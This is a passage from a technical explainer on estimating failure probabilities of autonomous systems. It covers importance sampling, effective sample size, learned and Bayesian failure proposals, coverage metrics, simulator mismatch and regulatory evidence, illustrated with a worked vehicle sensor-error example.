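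$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\} = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} q(\mathbf{x})\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $N$ runs:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}^{(i)}) \notin \psi\}, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}^{(i)})}{q(\mathbf{x}^{(i)})}$$

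The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can. The adversary can change its proposal after each run, provided each run's weight uses the proposal that run was sampled from. An optimiser that picks its next trajectory by a fixed rule has no $q$, so its runs can't be weighted this way.

For the vehicle, a simple proposal draws all 27 trajectories with equal probability. A run that ends with (0, 1, 2) then has a weight of 0.00081 × 27, or about 0.022, and one that ends with (2, 2, 2) has a weight of 0.000027. The variance of a single run's contribution is

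$$27 \sum_{\text{failing } \mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})^2 - P_{\text{fail}}^2 = 0.0000181 - 0.000001 = 0.0000171.$$

With ordinary random simulation, the variance per run is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, which is 58 times as large as with the uniform proposal. The uniform proposal therefore needs 1/58 as many runs for the same precision.

The best proposal is the failure distribution. It draws only failures, each with probability $p(\mathbf{x})/P_{\text{fail}}$, so every weight is $P_{\text{fail}}$, or 0.001, and a single run would give the exact answer. This proposal depends on the unknown failure probability, but it shows what an adversary should aim for.

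#### A proposal that misleads

A high failure rate doesn't make a proposal good. Suppose an adversary has found (2, 2, 2) and concentrates on similar runs by drawing an error of 2 with probability 0.98 and errors of 0 and 1 with probability 0.01 each. Then 97 per cent of runs end in a collision.

| Proposal | Runs that fail | Weights of failing runs | Runs for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
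| Disturbance model | 0.1% | 1 | 100,000 |
| All trajectories equally likely | 22% | 0.000027 to 0.022 | 1,700 |
| Errors of 2 nearly always | 97% | 0.000001 to 8.3 | 676,000 |
| Failure distribution | 100% | 0.001 | 1 |

The third proposal is nearly seven times worse than random simulation, because it almost never draws (0, 1, 2) or (1, 1, 2), the failures that account for most of the true value. In 82 per cent of batches of 1,000 runs, neither appears. The estimate is then about 0.00011, a ninth of the true value, and a second batch will probably give a similar result. If (0, 1, 2) appears once, it adds 0.0083, and the estimate rises to more than eight times the true value.

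The weights give a warning in both cases. The usual summary is the *effective sample size*, calculated here over the failing runs:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of failing runs if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if one weight dominates. In a typical batch without (0, 1, 2), about 970 collisions have an effective sample size of about 14, but if the batch includes one (0, 1, 2), the effective sample size is about 1. Corso and colleagues describe large weights and a small effective sample size as signs of a poor proposal.

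But the weights don't always show that a proposal is bad. If the adversary draws only (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2), in the proportion 9 to 1, every weight is 0.00001, so the effective sample size is perfect, but the estimate is 100 times too low. This proposal breaks the rule that $q$ must be able to produce every failure, and the weights can't reveal failures that it never draws. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues warn in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) that importance sampling can miss less likely failures in this way when the failures form separate groups.

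A sensible precaution is to draw half the runs from the disturbance model instead of the proposal and to compute every weight from the mixture of the two, so that no weight can exceed 2. For the proposal that nearly always draws errors of 2, this reduces the variance from seven times that of random simulation to about one and a half times. Among the related remedies listed in the survey, Kim and Kochenderfer (2016) limit the largest weights, and Uesato and others (2019) combine the weighted estimate with one from ordinary random runs.

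#### A guarantee for the weighted estimate

A standard error is itself estimated from the sampled runs, so it can be small when the sample misses the important failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error bound that holds at a stated confidence for a finite number of samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound for weighted runs if the tester knows the largest weight that a failing run could have. In the vehicle example, once the tester has shown that the ten most likely trajectories are safe, no other trajectory has a weight above 0.022 under the uniform proposal. The inequality then requires 883 runs to estimate the failure probability to within 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 1.84 million unweighted runs. Without those ten runs, the largest possible weight would be about 20, and the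 guarantee would be useless.

### Learning a better proposal

The best proposal for the vehicle depends on the state. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, give the general rule. Let $v(s)$ be the probability of failure from state $s$, and let $s'$ be the state that follows disturbance $x$. The adversary should draw $x$ with probability

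$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}.$$

They prove that runs generated this way follow the failure distribution exactly. When these terms are multiplied over a run, each $v(s')$ cancels with the $v(s)$ of the next step, which leaves the probability of the trajectory divided by the failure probability at the start.

For the vehicle, $v$ is 0.01 at a gap of 1, and 0.001 at gaps of 2 and 3. Under the rule, the first error has the same distribution as in real operation. At a gap of 2, the error is 1 with probability 0.09 × 0.01 / 0.001 = 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. At a gap of 1, it is always 2. The trajectory (0, 1, 2) therefore occurs in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of runs, which equals its share of the failure distribution.

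Computing $v$ is the hard part. In the left turn that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer simulate, each car has 900 possible states after rounding, so five cars have about $6 \times 10^{14}$ combinations. They split the scene into pairs, each with the tested car and one other, and solve each pair by dynamic programming (working backwards from failures). They then train a neural network to combine the answers for the full scene.

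| Adversary | Failure rate, two cars | Failure rate, five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9% | 0.27% |
| Dynamic programming | 16.7% | 22.2% |

The *cross-entropy method* repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous runs so far. Dynamic programming found 19 and 82 times as many failures. Compared with making all disturbances equally likely, it found only three and seven times as many, but its failures were much more probable. To keep the five-car problem manageable, the method lets only one other driver deviate at each step, so it can't find a collision that requires two drivers to deviate at once. The study left estimating the failure probability to future work, so these results only show how well the method finds failures.

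*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* learns a proposal that depends on the state by fitting it to a softened version of the failure distribution. On four systems with long runs, its estimates of failure probability were more accurate than those of random simulation and other importance sampling methods.

#### Sampling failures by Bayesian inference

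Delecki and colleagues treat failure as an observation and ask which disturbances probably led to it. They draw samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the probability to take large steps towards likely failures. They run many searches from different starting points so that the samples don't all come from one group of failures.

| System | Failing samples, random simulation | Failing samples, their method | Disturbance coverage, random simulation | Disturbance coverage, their method |
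|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.3% | 98% | 0.024 | 0.75 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.05% | 78% | 0.000000001 | 0.02 |
| Lunar lander | 0.003% | 16% | 0.000015 | 0.21 |

Each sample takes longer to compute, so the gain in failures per second was smaller, between about two-fold and nine-fold. In the lander's most likely failure, a small sensor error first makes the craft seem slightly too low, and then a larger one makes it seem too high just when it should increase thrust.

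The method samples from the failure distribution, which contains no information about how often failures happen, so the 98 per cent is not a failure probability. The method also needs a simulator that can compute gradients through the controller, so it isn't a black-box method.

#### Recent work on costly and complicated simulations

Researchers have been adapting importance sampling to simulations that take too long to repeat thousands of times. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate model to decide where to test. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, object that such methods usually use one set of simulations to train the surrogate and another to estimate the failure probability. Their method uses the same runs for both, and they report accurate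 estimates from relatively few runs.

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) builds the check on the weights into the algorithm. Before each update of its proposals, it calculates the effective sample size and, if this is too small, evens out the weights so that a few heavily weighted runs can't dominate. Long runs also require proposals with many parameters. With 50 steps and six disturbance values per step, a single bell-shaped proposal needs 45,150 numbers to describe how the values vary together. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) reduces the number of parameters by assuming that most of the variation lies in a few directions.

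Kruse and colleagues first train a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that converts simple random numbers into realistic simulation outcomes and can also run in reverse. They then look for a proposal distribution over the simple numbers, where separate groups of failures are easier to cover. In one test, on an F-16 that must pull out of a dive, they trained the network on a million simulated dives. The tester can change the definition of failure without retraining the network. However, the method draws its outcomes from the network rather than the simulator, so any error in the network affects the estimated failure probability.

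*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate driving failures. In one scenario, where failures had no common pattern, 21 per cent of its samples failed, while the cross-entropy method produced no failures. In another comparison, 90 per cent of the known failures had a diffusion sample close to them, compared with 48 per cent for the cross-entropy method. Comparing samples with known failures is a useful way to test an algorithm, but it requires a set of them, which a tester with a new system doesn't have.

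### Coverage of the possible disturbances

If the tester has no probabilities, or failures are too rare for their probability to be estimated, the tester can measure how thoroughly the tests have explored the possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

*Dispersion* is the radius of the largest empty ball, that is, the greatest distance from any possible trajectory to the nearest tested one. Because a single remote gap determines it, testers often average over a grid of $n$ points with spacing $\delta$ instead:

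$$C_{\text{disp}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test. A coverage of 1 means that every grid point has been tested. For the vehicle, with the 27 trajectories as the grid, coverage is the share of trajectories tested. Testing the ten most likely gives a coverage of only 37 per cent, although they account for 99.4 per cent of what happens in real operation. A tester who ran all 21 safe trajectories would reach 78 per cent without seeing a failure.

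*Star discrepancy* measures how evenly the tests are spread. It compares the share of tests in a region with the region's share of the total volume and reports the largest difference. Suppose the sensor error can take any value from 0 to 1. Tests at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 have a star discrepancy of 0.125. If the four tests are at 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, the region from 0 to 0.2 contains all of them but only a fifth of the volume, so the value is 0.8. (The survey takes the maximum over all possible subregions. That would always give 1, because a region can consist of tiny pieces around the tests. The standard definition allows only boxes with one corner at the origin.)

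Neither measure accounts for danger. An adversary that concentrates on the most threatening disturbances scores worse than one that spreads its runs evenly, and evenly spaced tests can all miss a narrow range of errors that causes a crash. The measures also become uninformative for long runs. For a trajectory with 300 disturbance values, a grid with only two points per value has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ points, so a million tests cover practically none of it. In the crosswalk test, Delecki and colleagues' method found a wide variety of collisions, but its coverage was only 0.02.

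Coverage can still help compare two searches of the same problem, and a low value can show that a search explored only a small part of the space. Measuring coverage over states instead of disturbances makes long runs easier to handle, but the highest possible value may then be far below 1 because many states are unreachable.

### When the model is wrong

All the bounds and estimates so far describe the simulated system under the assumed disturbance model. Suppose the vehicle's sensor actually makes an error of 2 in 2 per cent of readings, instead of the assumed 1 per cent, and correct readings are less frequent by the same amount. The failure probability is then 0.11 × 0.02 = 0.0022, more than twice the estimate. A tester who ran a million random simulations with the original disturbance model would report 0.001 with a standard error of 3 per cent. More runs would reduce the standard error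 without correcting the model.

A mistake in the disturbance model is fairly easy to correct if the tester has saved the disturbances and the proposal's probabilities. The new model changes only the numerator of each weight, so the same runs give a new estimate without further simulation. Collecting data for the new model is also practical, because it requires no crashes and about 10,000 sensor readings are enough to measure an error rate of 1 per cent to within a tenth of its value. The readings should come from varied conditions, or they will miss errors that persist.

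A mistake in the simulator itself is harder to correct, especially if it hides failures. If the simulator leaves out the vehicle's plausibility check, it produces false collisions, and an engineer can discover the mistake by replaying them on better equipment. If the simulator includes a check that the real vehicle lacks, the failure probability appears to be one in a million when it is really one in 1,000. Nothing in the simulation results would look wrong, because there are no false collisions to investigate.

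Real tests are therefore needed even after a successful simulation, but they can't simply repeat it. Showing on a real vehicle that the failure probability is below 0.001 would again take 2,995 runs without a collision. A smaller set of real runs can check whether the simulator correctly predicts speeds, stopping distances and sensor readings, particularly in the situations the adversary exploited.

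Sakano and colleagues used a regulator's rules to guide the retraining of two robot controllers, which raised the rate of compliance with those rules by an average of 43.8 per cent. On a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, compliance with the rule for smooth navigation improved by 27 per cent. This suggests that an improvement can carry over to a real robot, but it doesn't test whether a failure probability from simulation would be correct on the road.

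#### What a regulator can conclude

Sakano and colleagues propose that a regulator examine recorded runs and separate frequent violations from rare but severe ones, which call for a closer look at unusual situations. They do not specify how to choose the runs. In one test, they recorded 100 runs of a controller for a racing game. Even if none had broken a rule, 100 independent runs would rule out only violation rates above about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

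Simulation can supply far more runs, but the regulator has to trust the simulator. The European Union's 2022 regulation on type approval for fully automated vehicles accepts simulation as evidence and requires manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, including by comparing results with physical tests. To assess a claimed failure probability, a regulator would also want to know where the disturbance model came from, whether the runs were independent or weighted, and how many failures the manufacturer found and fixed before the final count began.
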